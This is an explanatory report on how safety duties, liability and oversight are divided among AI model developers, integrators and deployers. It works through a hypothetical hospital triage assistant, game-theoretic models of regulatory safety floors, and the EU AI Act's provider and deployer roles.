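# Dividing Safety Responsibility Between AI Model Developers, Integrators and Deployers

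## The firms in the chain and what each can know and control

Most artificial intelligence (AI) products pass through several organisations before anyone uses them. One company trains a general model, others build products on it, and a hospital, bank or school deploys one of those products. Each organisation usually makes only some of the choices that affect safety. Dividing safety responsibility means settling who must take which precautions, who pays if someone is harmed anyway, and which public body oversees the firms. Legislators have begun to answer these questions in statutes, courts answer them case by case, and firms answer many of them in their contracts.

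The chain starts with a foundation model, which is trained on broad data and which other firms can adapt to many uses. The *developer* is the firm that trains it. An *integrator* builds a product or system on a model, often another firm's, and a *deployer* puts the finished system to use under its own authority. A *user* operates the system, usually as an employee of the deployer, and an *affected person* is subject to the result but had no part in producing it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the integrator the "deployer", while the EU's AI Act uses that term for the organisation that puts the system to use. The Act's legal tests for each role are more exact than these working definitions.

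The split between firms has an economic cause. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, note that few organisations can assemble the data, scarce expertise and computing power that an advanced model demands. Everyone else can rent the result cheaply through an application programming interface (API), which lets one firm's software send requests to another's. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, distinguishes systems that rely on an outside API from those built in-house and those that a supplier builds or adapts for one customer.

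### A triage assistant and its three firms

Suppose a developer sells API access to a language model. A small software company uses the model to build an assistant for emergency-department triage (the sorting of arriving patients by urgency), and a hospital buys the assistant. A nurse types in the patient's complaint and vital signs. The assistant adds the software company's instructions, sends everything to the model on the developer's servers, and returns a suggested urgency category with a short reason. The nurse accepts or overrides the suggestion. That decision can affect whether the patient waits ten minutes or four hours, and the patient may never learn that software was involved.

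The example is invented, but Brown describes a similar one. A company makes a tool that checks lung X-rays for signs of cancer. It buys a voice-recognition model from a second company so that doctors can dictate comments, and sells the combined product to a hospital.

In the triage chain, with the developer hosting the model, the practical powers would typically fall out like this:

| | Developer | Integrator (software company) | Deployer (hospital) |
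|---|---|---|---|
| See the training data | Yes, apart from what its own suppliers hold back | Only what the developer discloses | Only what the integrator passes on |
| Test the model | Fully, before and after release | By its outputs, through the API | Only inside the product |
| Test the product | Rarely; it may not know the product exists | Yes, on sample cases | Yes, with its own staff and patients |
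| Watch patients' outcomes | No | Only if the hospital reports them | Yes |
| Change the model | Yes | Can rewrite its instructions, and sometimes train the model further | No |
| Switch the product off | Yes, by cutting API access | Yes, for every hospital | Yes, in its own department |

Only the hospital finds out whether the man the assistant placed at the back of the queue was having a heart attack, yet it is the only party that cannot alter the model at all. The developer can alter it without asking. Cobbe and colleagues describe how providers of AI services write contracts that let them change, withdraw or cancel a service at will, while disclaiming legal accountability for what happens through its use. An update could therefore change the assistant's suggestions overnight, even if nobody at the hospital or the software company had changed anything.

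All three firms can shut down the AI, but they differ in how much they can shut down. The hospital can stop one department's assistant, while the developer can stop every product that depends on the model, including products that are dangerous to lose suddenly. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters and run them. A software company running its own copy can alter the model or leave it alone, and the developer can't shut that copy down.

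### Duty, liability and oversight

The word "responsibility" covers several obligations that the law can assign to different firms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often conflate responsibility with liability, the obligation to pay for harm after it has occurred. A safety duty is a legal obligation to take precautions, whether or not harm has occurred. If the hospital had a duty to test the assistant on past cases before nurses relied on it, skipping the test would be a breach even if every patient did well.

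Public oversight is the power of an authority to inspect, demand information, order changes and penalise. It can be as divided as the chain of firms. For Brown's X-ray tool, the UK's medicines and devices regulator assesses the tool's safety, the Care Quality Commission assesses the hospital's care, and the Information Commissioner's Office can ask for documents about the models because they process patients' data.

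A statute could assign these obligations to different parties, requiring the developer to test the model, the hospital to compensate the patient, and the software company to undergo inspections. Accountability connects the obligations. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, under which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum (a regulator, a court, sometimes the public) that can question it, judge it and perhaps impose sanctions. An accountability gap exists where no party is both answerable for a harm or task and able to act on it.

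### Many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this difficulty in 1996, long before foundation models, as the "problem of many hands" in computing. When many people contribute to a system, those closest to an accident may not have made the decisions that led to it, so it is hard to say who is to blame. Cooper and colleagues set out the four levels at which Nissenbaum saw the problem. Software comes from institutions in which no single person answers for every development decision. Within them, scattered groups of engineers write separate modules. The finished program depends on other programs, and it runs on hardware whose failures can be hard to tell apart from faults in the code.

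Foundation models add what Cooper and colleagues call a recursive turn, since the component an integrator uses was itself built by many contributors. The developer designs the model for general use, while the integrator has a narrow use in mind. If the model performs badly on triage notes, the fault may lie with a developer who said too little about its limits or with a software company that never checked whether it suited emergency medicine. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can address.

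Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, studies the same problem inside large organisations and accepts fewer excuses. One common excuse is that someone else would have done it anyway. Thompson argues that if we accept this from one person, everyone else can say the same, until nobody is responsible. Ignorance is an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. So the software company could not defend itself by saying that the hospital would otherwise have bought a rival's assistant. A hospital that never asked which patients the assistant had been tried on would also have a weak claim to ignorance.

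Thompson also recognizes that looking backwards for a culprit often fails because the people who knew of a defect may not have been the ones with the power to fix it. His remedy is to appoint overseers in advance to watch the structure and correct it. He acknowledges the irony that this adds more hands, though hands "with more precisely defined responsibilities". This is harder to do across a chain of firms. A chief executive can appoint an overseer for a whole company, but the developer, the software company and the hospital have no common superior unless a contract or a law creates one.

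### The accountability horizon

Separate firms also know less about one another than colleagues do. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which an actor cannot see. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but it may know nothing about firms further along the chain. The triage developer may know little about the software company beyond its billing details, because AI services typically make few checks on who their customers are or what they intend. The hospital knows the software company but may have no idea who labelled the data behind the model.

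A sound risk assessment requires knowledge of how one firm built the technology and where another firm uses it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases no actor has enough knowledge of, or control over, both. They therefore doubt that laws built around risk management suit these chains. This conclusion goes somewhat further than their evidence, because they analyse how the chains work but do not measure how much firms tell each other. They also list partial remedies, such as requiring providers to learn their customers' purposes at sign-up, as banks do, but expect these to reveal only a step or two more of the chain.

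A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a firm places ahead of whatever the user types. Several firms in a chain can each add one, but each can see only its own, according to *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias arising from such prompts. Suppose the developer instructs its model to avoid alarming people about their health, and the software company instructs it to give a single category and a brief reason. Each instruction is sensible alone, but together they might lead the assistant to understate urgency, and neither firm would find the cause by reading its own prompt. Reed and colleagues list such interactions among the reasons risks stay hidden from the organisation at the end of the chain. Firms also withhold what they know, probably for commercial confidentiality, and sometimes a firm does not realise that it has created a risk.

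How far a firm can see along the chain can also change. Cobbe and colleagues observed in 2023 that the path data takes through a chain can depend on the input, so the full list of participants may be clear only afterwards. Agents, AI systems that choose and carry out steps towards a goal, make the participants even harder to predict because they can call on outside software and, as Reed and colleagues stress, recruit other AI systems as assistants. If the triage assistant were an agent that consulted an outside service about a patient's medicines, the hospital might not know about that service until it read an incident report.

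### What the real chains look like

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) give the best current picture of the chain in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They ran monthly web searches on 36 large model providers, gathered more than 13,000 public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract who supplies, funds, owns or works with whom. After filtering, the map contains 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. These form a network with loops rather than a single chain, and some firms are suppliers in one relationship and customers in another. Some links run through intermediaries. For example, one entry records that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accesses OpenAI's language models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service.

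Among companies with established ties, the best-connected tenth hold about 80% of those ties. Concentration is greatest in computing hardware, followed by models, and it has been rising even as more organisations join the network. This fits Cobbe and colleagues' account of bargaining power, in which customers depend heavily on a provider that depends only a little on each of them. A small software company lacks the power to demand its provider's training records. Brown makes the same point about small British suppliers, some of which will lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk in what they sell.

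The map by Cen and colleagues counts documented relationships, not money, so the 80% is not a market share. When they checked 50 entries by hand, 45 were fully correct, and four of the other five had sources they could no longer check. Coverage is the larger problem, because the search starts from model providers and relies on news articles and press releases. Such a search will find a billion-dollar investment but miss most hospitals that buy triage software, so the evidence is thinnest at the end of the chain, where patients are.

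### Four tests that disagree

Four tests recur in arguments about where to place a duty: which firm knows of the risk, which controls it, which can prevent the harm at least cost, and which can afford to pay. The control test is the oldest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it makes no sense to blame someone for an accident she had no power to avoid. The ability-to-pay test is more pragmatic. Cooper and colleagues note that the law may hold a party accountable because it can afford to pay, even when it did not directly cause the harm.

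The tests can point to all three firms for a single failure. For example, the assistant might give low urgency to elderly patients whose heart attacks cause tiredness and nausea but no chest pain. The hospital is likely to know first, because it sees who collapses in the waiting room. The developer controls the model that produced the suggestion. The software company can probably prevent the harm at the lowest cost, by adding a rule that sends every such patient to a senior nurse, and one rule would protect every hospital it serves. Retraining the model would cost far more and might disturb other customers' products, while having a second nurse check every case would take up hospital staff time on every shift. However, the software company is small and likely to be the least able of the three to pay for the harm.

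The answers change with the type of failure. If the suggestions drift because the developer has replaced the model with a newer version, the developer knows of the change first, controls it, and can prevent harm cheaply by keeping the old version available while customers retest. If the hospital starts using the assistant on children when the software company tested it only on adults, the hospital is best placed to know of the change, control it, and prevent harm at the lowest cost. The tests work better for assigning particular precautions than for picking one responsible firm.

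Some oppose spreading the burden. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), which draws on public comments to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, cites the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, as urging regulators to focus on the organisations that operate AI systems, on the grounds that their decisions matter most to the effect on society. Other commenters pointed to developers' privileged knowledge, and NTIA concluded that both developers and operators should be accountable. Cobbe and colleagues warn that when the law gives production duties to a downstream firm, that firm cannot meet them, may be tempted to pretend that it can, and shields the firm that built the technology.

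Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated organisation at the end of the chain primarily responsible, and have the others share responsibility according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. This seems the more workable view for the triage case, but they also cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor for the principle that a responsible party needs knowledge and control at the same time. In the missed heart attacks, the hospital has the knowledge and the developer has much of the control. No division of duties will do much good, then, unless information crosses the handoffs, the points where a model, system or task passes from one firm, or one unit of a firm, to the next. NTIA accordingly wants information about intended uses to go down the chain and information about actual effects to come back up.

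A vertically integrated firm performs several stages of the chain itself, as the triage developer would if it built the assistant and sold it directly to hospitals, while in an unbundled chain separate firms perform them. Real companies fall between the two. Cobbe and colleagues found large providers that own the data centres, the models and the customer interfaces but hire outside firms to label data, and some that sell access to other companies' models alongside their own. Integration removes the contract between developer and integrator, and with it some of the reasons for secrecy, but one unit may still not know what another has done. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies and found that documentation standards differed from team to team and that there was uncertainty over whose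 job the documentation was.

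## How a duty on one firm changes the safety effort of the others

In the example of the missed heart attacks, the software company could probably prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The idea that this should decide who takes the precaution comes from the economics of accident law. In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi wrote of the *least-cost avoider*, the party who can avoid an accident at the lower cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) drew on the idea in a test for when someone should pay for an accident regardless of fault. If one party can prevent the accident alone, anything the other spends on prevention is wasted.

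Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that this reasoning assumes either party can take a fixed precaution that is sufficient by itself. Precautions in an AI product are more often partial. Suppose missed heart attacks cause losses of £100,000 a year. The software company can halve the loss by spending £10,000 on a rule that sends doubtful cases to a senior nurse, and the developer can halve it by spending £20,000 on better training. If both act, a quarter of the loss remains. The total cost of precautions and remaining losses is £60,000 if only the software company acts, £70,000 if only the developer does, and £55,000 if both do. A law that put the whole duty on the least-cost avoider, here the software company, would therefore cost £5,000 more overall than having both act.

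When both parties can reduce a risk, Shavell's aim is to minimise the sum of what they spend on care and the harm that still occurs. If injurers always pay in full, victims have nothing at stake and spend nothing on care, even when they could have reduced the risk. Shavell shows that the law can get proper care from both parties by setting a standard for one and leaving the remaining loss with the other. To set the right standard, however, the court generally needs to know how each party's effort affects the risk.

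*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that when several parties can each reduce expected harm, a rule that leaves one of them with no exposure to the loss encourages that party to underinvest in safety. In its example, a human supervisor who approves an agent's last step is exposed to the loss, but the designer of the memory component that caused the error is not.

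Shavell's injurer and victim are strangers, whereas a developer and an integrator do business together, share the proceeds and work in sequence. Each can therefore adjust its effort to what it expects the other to do.

### A game with two firms and a safety floor

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, model that adjustment as a game. Their "generalist" makes a general-purpose model and their "domain specialist" adapts it for a particular market, so the two correspond to the developer and the integrator. Each firm can invest in performance and in safety, where safety covers anything that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as output filters or research into unsafe uses. The game runs in four steps:

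1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, a floor, for the developer, the integrator, both or neither.
2. The developer builds the model up from zero to some level of performance and safety, or stays out.
3. The integrator takes the model as it finds it and adds performance, safety or both, or stays out.
4. The product earns revenue, which the firms divide in a set proportion. If either stayed out, both earn nothing.

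The integrator's safety floor applies to the finished product, so the developer's safety work counts towards it. Each firm pays only for the safety it adds. Costs are quadratic, so doubling a safety investment quadruples its cost.

In the base case the cost coefficients are 1, a unit of performance or safety brings in revenue of 1, and each firm takes half the revenue. Write p₀ and s₀ for the performance and safety that the developer delivers, and p₁ and s₁ for the levels in the finished product. The firms then earn:

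Developer: ½(p₁ + s₁) − p₀² − s₀²

Integrator: ½(p₁ + s₁) − (p₁ − p₀)² − (s₁ − s₀)²

The solution starts with the integrator, which moves last. Each additional unit of safety is worth ½ to the integrator, but its cost rises with the amount already added, so the integrator stops at 0.25, where the added cost equals the added benefit. The developer can foresee this choice and, because it has the same trade-off, also adds 0.25. The product therefore reaches a safety level of 0.5. Performance also reaches 0.5, and each firm earns 0.375.

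If the regulator now requires the integrator to reach 0.4, final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, because the developer can rely on the integrator to meet the requirement alone. Without the rule, an integrator that received a model with no safety investment would stop at 0.25. With the rule, it must continue to 0.4, so the developer can cut its own safety investment from 0.25 to zero. The developer saves 0.0625 in costs and loses 0.05 in revenue, its half of the revenue lost through lower safety. Its earnings rise to 0.3875. The integrator now pays for all the safety in a product that earns less, and its earnings fall to 0.2275.

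Laufer and colleagues use the term *backfiring* for a safety rule that leaves the product less safe than no rule at all. In the base case, backfiring starts at a floor of 0.375, where the developer's saving equals its lost revenue, and ends at 0.5. The table gives results for several rules, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Safety floor | Developer's safety investment | Final safety | Developer earns | Integrator earns |
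|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 on the integrator | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3875 | 0.2275 |
| 0.7 on the integrator | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5375 | 0.0475 |
| 0.4 on the developer | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.3525 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 on the developer and 1.0 on the integrator | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

A stricter floor on the integrator alone makes the product safer, but the developer still contributes nothing and takes most of the gain. With a floor above 0.75, the integrator would leave the market unless the developer took back some of the safety work.

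The last row may look odd because the rule only removes options, yet both firms earn more. Each firm gets half the revenue from the other's safety work without paying for it, so each would like the other to do more. They could agree to both do more, but the integrator moves last and would earn more by stopping at its usual 0.25. The developer knows this, so it doesn't do more either. Floors on both firms make the agreement binding, which is why Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a commitment device.

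The paper leaves vertical integration to future work, but its formulas imply that, in the base case, a single firm performing both stages at the same costs would choose safety of 1.0 without any rule. The separate firms each keep half the revenue from an extra unit of safety. The single firm would keep all of it, so it would invest twice as much at each stage. It would also double performance and earn 1.0 in total, compared with a combined 0.75 for the separate firms without regulation and 0.875 under joint floors. The shortfall in the unregulated chain comes entirely from the way the firms divide the revenue.

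### How far the result extends

Backfiring can also occur outside the base case, which uses convenient numbers. Suppose that adding p of performance and s of safety costs a firm ap² + bs² + 2kps, and that the market pays w for a unit of performance and v for a unit of safety. Investing in one makes the other more expensive if k is positive and cheaper if k is negative. Laufer and colleagues prove that backfiring occurs whenever, for both firms, k is less than all three of √(ab), av/w and bw/v. In the base case, k is 0 and all three bounds are 1.

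The bounds ensure that each firm would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. There is then always a safety floor for the integrator, slightly below the level the unregulated product would have reached, that makes the product less safe. (The printed theorem uses the symbol for the developer's own safety level instead of the product's. This appears to be a slip, because in the base case a floor just below the developer's 0.25 would change nothing.) If the market rewarded only performance, safety would start at zero and no rule could lower it.

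Under a second theorem, floors slightly above what each firm would have done anyway raise safety and leave both firms better off if k is within the same bounds and not too far below zero. When safety and performance strongly reinforce each other, the market may already reward joint investment enough that extra requirements raise safety but not profits.

The theorems prove that a harmful floor exists, but not that regulators are likely to choose one. The simulations are more informative about that likelihood. Laufer and colleagues used the base case's costs to solve 49,686 games, covering 507 pairs of floors and 98 ways of splitting the revenue. They then let the firms bargain over the split under three rules, and some floors backfired under all three. But the harmful floors occupied a narrow range and did modest damage, while the mutually beneficial ones covered a wider range. In the base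 case, the product lost at most a quarter of its safety.

The range of harmful floors depends on bargaining power. In the first version of the paper, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) also analysed a simpler game in which the firms invest only in safety, and found that a larger revenue share for the developer made backfiring more widespread and more severe. Under the base case's formulas, harmful floors start at 0.45 when the developer takes a fifth of the revenue and at 0.3 when it takes four-fifths. This is a concern for AI, where a few large developers supply many small integrators.

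### Assumptions that matter

The game treats safety as a single number to which both firms add, so the integrator can make up for whatever the developer leaves undone. Some real gaps can be filled this way, as when a software company compensates for an overconfident model by sending more cases to a nurse. Others are harder to fill. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer observes that a company whose software summarises doctors' notes cannot easily identify weaknesses inherited from the base model.

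It is unclear how a minimum safety standard for the integrator would affect the developer's safety effort. If the integrator could not meet the standard without the developer's help, a developer that cut back would lose the sale, so the standard would be less likely to backfire. But if the standard measured only what the integrator could fix, the developer could neglect everything else and the product would still pass.

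Full compliance is another strong assumption. In the base case with a floor of 0.4, suppose the developer cuts its investment to zero because it expects the integrator to comply, but the integrator only pretends to. The integrator invests just 0.25, the level that serves its own interests, and the product ends up half as safe as it would have been with no rule. Cobbe and colleagues warn that downstream firms that cannot meet their duties may feign compliance, so this is a practical concern.

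The firms' earnings also leave out harm to other people. In the game, safety benefits the firms only by raising revenue, so Laufer and colleagues' finding that regulation can benefit all the players does not cover patients. The integrated firm's safety level of 1.0 is the most profitable level. If each unit of safety also spared outsiders harm worth 1, the best level for everyone together would be 2.0, which is higher than both the integrated firm's level and the joint floors in the table.

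*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes deployers who choose how much effort to put into checking AI output and who each bear some fraction of the damage to society when a bad result gets through. As lax enforcement or diffuse, delayed harm pushes that fraction toward zero, the effort put into checking also approaches zero. Part of the benefit of checking also goes to other deployers, who learn from the resulting precedents and tools. The hospital in the triage example has no counterpart in Laufer and colleagues' two-firm game, but it could also be tempted to check less. If it trusted the software company's tests and expected to bear little of the harm from a mistake, it would have less reason to run its own tests.

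Finally, in the game, the integrator can add safety but never remove it. In a footnote to their June 2025 version, Laufer and colleagues acknowledge evidence that fine-tuning (further training a model for a particular purpose) can degrade its safety, especially when the model's weights are open. A floor on the developer would then guarantee less than it appears to. The software company might receive a model with sound safeguards, train it on triage notes to improve its accuracy, and weaken the safeguards without noticing. This strengthens the case for testing the finished product, whatever duties the developer has.

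### A rival model in which floors do not backfire

Tsoy (2026) reaches a different conclusion in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, using a model with one developer and several competing customers. The developer first decides how much safety data to collect for training. It then negotiates an access fee with each customer, and the customers can collect more data themselves before competing for sales. Accidents cost the customers money. Tsoy's example is a travel agency whose chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking and damages the agency's reputation. More data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

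Each customer in this game has a target level of safety and adds to the developer's work until total safety reaches it. A minimum safety level imposed on customers has no effect if it is below their target. If it is above the target, customers add more, and the developer invests at least as much as before. A minimum imposed on the developer also doesn't reduce total safety, though customers may do less safety work as a result.

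Tsoy attributes the contrast to Laufer and colleagues' game having simpler costs, no competition between customers and no detailed bargaining process. The main difference seems to be what the developer gets paid for. In Laufer and colleagues' game, its revenue depends on the safety of the finished product, so once a binding floor fixes that safety level, further work earns the developer nothing. In Tsoy's game, a safer model lowers the cost of each customer's own safety work, and the developer can charge for that saving even when the law has fixed the final safety level.

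Which game better describes a real chain therefore depends on whether integrators can recognise a safer model and will pay more for it. The accountability horizon gives some reason to doubt that they can. Laufer and colleagues note that competition between developers could help, because integrators could choose developers that had invested enough in safety.

The developer in Tsoy's model may still underinvest in safety, because each negotiation gives it only part of the value that its safety work creates. Its customers would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they bargain separately and don't pool their payments. Strict floors also reduce profits, which may slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. Like Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy assumes that the regulator can enforce its floors perfectly. The analysis covers everyday errors that more data can reduce and excludes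 catastrophic risks, so it provides little evidence on whether market incentives would protect against them.

Neither model is based on measurements of how AI firms respond to regulation. Laufer and colleagues describe their findings as existence results, not direct policy prescriptions, and look to other industries for comparisons. The closest is probably parcel delivery. Journalists documented fatal crashes involving Amazon's delivery contractors, and Amazon policies that put those contractors under pressure. Amazon denied liability, saying the contractors were responsible. Some labour regulators have responded with the idea of joint employment, under which the firms that shape a worker's conditions share the duty to protect that worker.

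Laufer and colleagues' other main comparison fits the game less well. In the 1990s, US courts held the online service Prodigy liable for users' posts because it moderated them, but did not hold CompuServe liable because it didn't moderate. Congress then passed Section 230, which shields online services from such claims, partly out of concern that providers would stop moderating. The episode shows a legal rule discouraging precautions by penalising the effort itself, whereas the developer in the game cuts back because someone else has to do the work. Neither case measures how much effort an upstream firm withdrew after a rule took effect.

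### Regulating uses, models or both

One argument for regulating mainly how AI is used is that the same model poses different dangers in different settings. An error that would be a nuisance in a grammar checker could delay treatment in an emergency department. Integrators and deployers know the setting, and they are the last to influence the product before it reaches the public. Rules for each sector can also reflect its particular risks. However, Laufer and colleagues noted in 2025 that such rules may burden small firms, slow adoption and fail to reach the companies with the most influence over the technology. In their game-theoretic model, a modest rule can also let those companies put less effort into safety.

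A safeguard in a model can protect every product built on it, which is the main advantage of regulating mainly models. In Tsoy's game, the return on the developer's safety work therefore grows with the number of customers. In Laufer and colleagues' game, a floor on the developer alone never backfires. A floor of 0.4 raises final safety to 0.65 because the integrator still adds its usual 0.25. But the developer pays for the improvement while the integrator collects most of the benefit, so developers have a reason to resist such rules. Developers also cannot foresee every use, and duties on them alone would give what Laufer and colleagues call a "free pass" to integrators who profit from dangerous uses.

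The argument for regulating both firms is that each has work the other can't do well. Laufer compares regulating only integrators to a food safety law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks. For the clinical-notes product, Laufer assigns training, general evaluation, safeguards and documentation to the model's developer, and clinical validation, human review and error monitoring to the software company.

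Duties on both firms can still backfire if the developer's floor is too low. In the base case, a floor of 0.1 on the developer and 0.4 on the integrator backfires because the developer gains by dropping to 0.1 and leaving the rest to the integrator. If the regulator raises the developer's floor to 0.12, the developer no longer gains by cutting back, so it stays at 0.25 and the product stays at 0.5. A developer floor of 0.25, the level the developer would have chosen anyway, prevents backfiring whatever the integrator's floor is.

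To set the most profitable pair of floors, 0.5 and 1.0, a regulator would need the kind of detailed knowledge of costs that Shavell's court needs and regulators rarely have. It would need to know much less to keep firms from reducing their precautions. If it wanted to leave most of the work with integrators, it could begin by requiring developers to keep up the precautions they already take.

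## When the law treats a firm as developer, integrator or deployer

A safety floor for developers or integrators is of little use unless the law makes clear which firm has which role. In the triage example, the roles look clear on the day of the sale, but the hospital might later put its own name on the assistant, train it on local records or start using it on children. The EU's AI Act has detailed rules for such changes. It assigns duties based on what a firm does with a particular model or system, so one firm can hold several roles at once and can take on a new one unintentionally.

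### The EU's roles and duties

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with its latest changes. Under Article 3, a *provider* develops a general-purpose AI model or an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, even if it charges nothing. The Act's definition of *deployer* matches this report's working definition, except that it excludes personal, non-professional use. An integrator that sells its product under its own name is the provider of the system, and the developer is the provider of the model.

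| Role under the Act | In the triage chain | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider (Article 53) | Developer | Document the model, inform integrators, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk (Article 55) | Developer, if the model is capable enough | Also test the model (including by attacking it), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | 2 August 2025 |
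| Provider of a high-risk system (Article 16) | Software company | Manage risks, control data quality, design for human oversight, show that the system meets the requirements | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system (Article 26) | Hospital | Follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

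The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of a computation. Below that level, developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public are generally exempt from the duties to document it and inform integrators.

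Article 26 also requires the hospital to stop using the assistant if it has reason to think the assistant presents a serious risk. The hospital must also tell patients that it is using the assistant on them, which they might otherwise never learn.

The last two rows of the table apply only to high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, as it does emergency patient triage. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that an outside body must assess. The triage assistant could qualify on both grounds.

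A provider can also conclude that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for an assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that an authority can overrule such a conclusion. The paper comes from CERRE, a Brussels research centre, and its series had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft. The software company would probably struggle to defend a conclusion of no significant risk, since suggesting an urgency category is close to doing the assessment itself.

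### A timetable that starts with models

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to its recitals, late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. CERRE reports that the Commission had wanted to tie the start to the readiness of standards and guidance, but legislators chose fixed dates. The rules for listed uses such as triage now start on 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028.

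The duties of model providers already apply, although developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into line. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. In late 2026, the triage developer therefore has duties specific to its role, while the high-risk duties of the software company and the hospital are still a year away. Medical-device and data-protection law may bind the company and the hospital in the meantime. For now, the AI Act regulates mainly models, and Laufer and colleagues warned that this option can give integrators a "free pass".

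A transitional rule could prolong this. The high-risk rules won't apply to the assistant if the software company puts it on the market before they start and never significantly changes its design. If a system is intended for public authorities, however, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030. A company selling to private hospitals might therefore put off a useful redesign to keep its exemption.

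### How another firm becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use.
2. It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot, so that the system becomes high-risk.

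The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that specific system. It must still give the new provider information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

If the hospital gives the triage assistant its own brand name, it becomes the provider and must be able to show that the assistant meets the Act's requirements, even though the software is unchanged. This is partly reasonable, because patients and nurses who see the hospital's name will expect answers from the hospital. But it also gives the duty to the party that knows least about the model. The Act allows contracts to allocate the obligations differently, so a well-advised hospital would either negotiate for the software company to keep them or keep the assistant's original name.

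A new purpose is harder to identify. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems make providers responsible for describing that purpose clearly, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

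Suppose the software company's instructions cover only adults and the hospital starts using the assistant on children. The rule for systems that *become* high-risk doesn't apply, because this one already was. The hospital may have made a substantial modification, since that term covers changes to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system, but only if it also changed the system itself. If it changed only which patients it uses the assistant on, it would still be a deployer, but would have broken its duty to follow the instructions.

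CERRE would presume that moving from one listed use to another is a substantial modification, but finds the law unclear on whether expanding a single listed use is one too. The classification matters because a deployer in breach would have to stop using the assistant on children, while a new provider could continue once it had shown that the modified system met the requirements.

The rule on newly high-risk systems could apply to a hospital that never bought the triage assistant. The hospital might license a general chatbot for office work, and a manager might then write a prompt template that sorts arriving patients by urgency. In a similar case, CERRE concludes that a company becomes a provider when it uses a general system to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The hospital would become one too, even though it trained no model. If the chatbot's supplier had ruled out high-risk uses,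 the hospital would have all of a provider's duties and perhaps no right to the supplier's help. CERRE thinks a separate duty on component suppliers might still apply, but considers the point unsettled.

The legal position is less clear if nurses use the chatbot only to summarise patients' notes. An agent could also start ranking patients as one step in a wider task, even though nobody at the hospital chose that purpose. CERRE observes that Article 25 fits such systems poorly because the article assumes that someone made a deliberate choice about deployment.

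### What makes a modification substantial

A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment (the process of demonstrating that a system meets the high-risk requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. Every later change is therefore judged against the first assessment, and CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice over how broad to make it. If the software company plans for regular retraining on new triage notes and assesses the limits within which performance may vary, retraining within those limits should not count as a substantial modification. If the company assesses only a fixed version, a hospital that retrains its own copy is much more likely to become the provider.

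The substantial modification test works less well when systems depend on one another. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's software to score patients' risk before surgery, and a second vendor's ward alarm sets its sensitivity by that score. The first vendor releases an update that it had planned and assessed, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm may now perform worse because its vendor validated it against the old scores. Patients face a new risk, but neither vendor has made a substantial modification.

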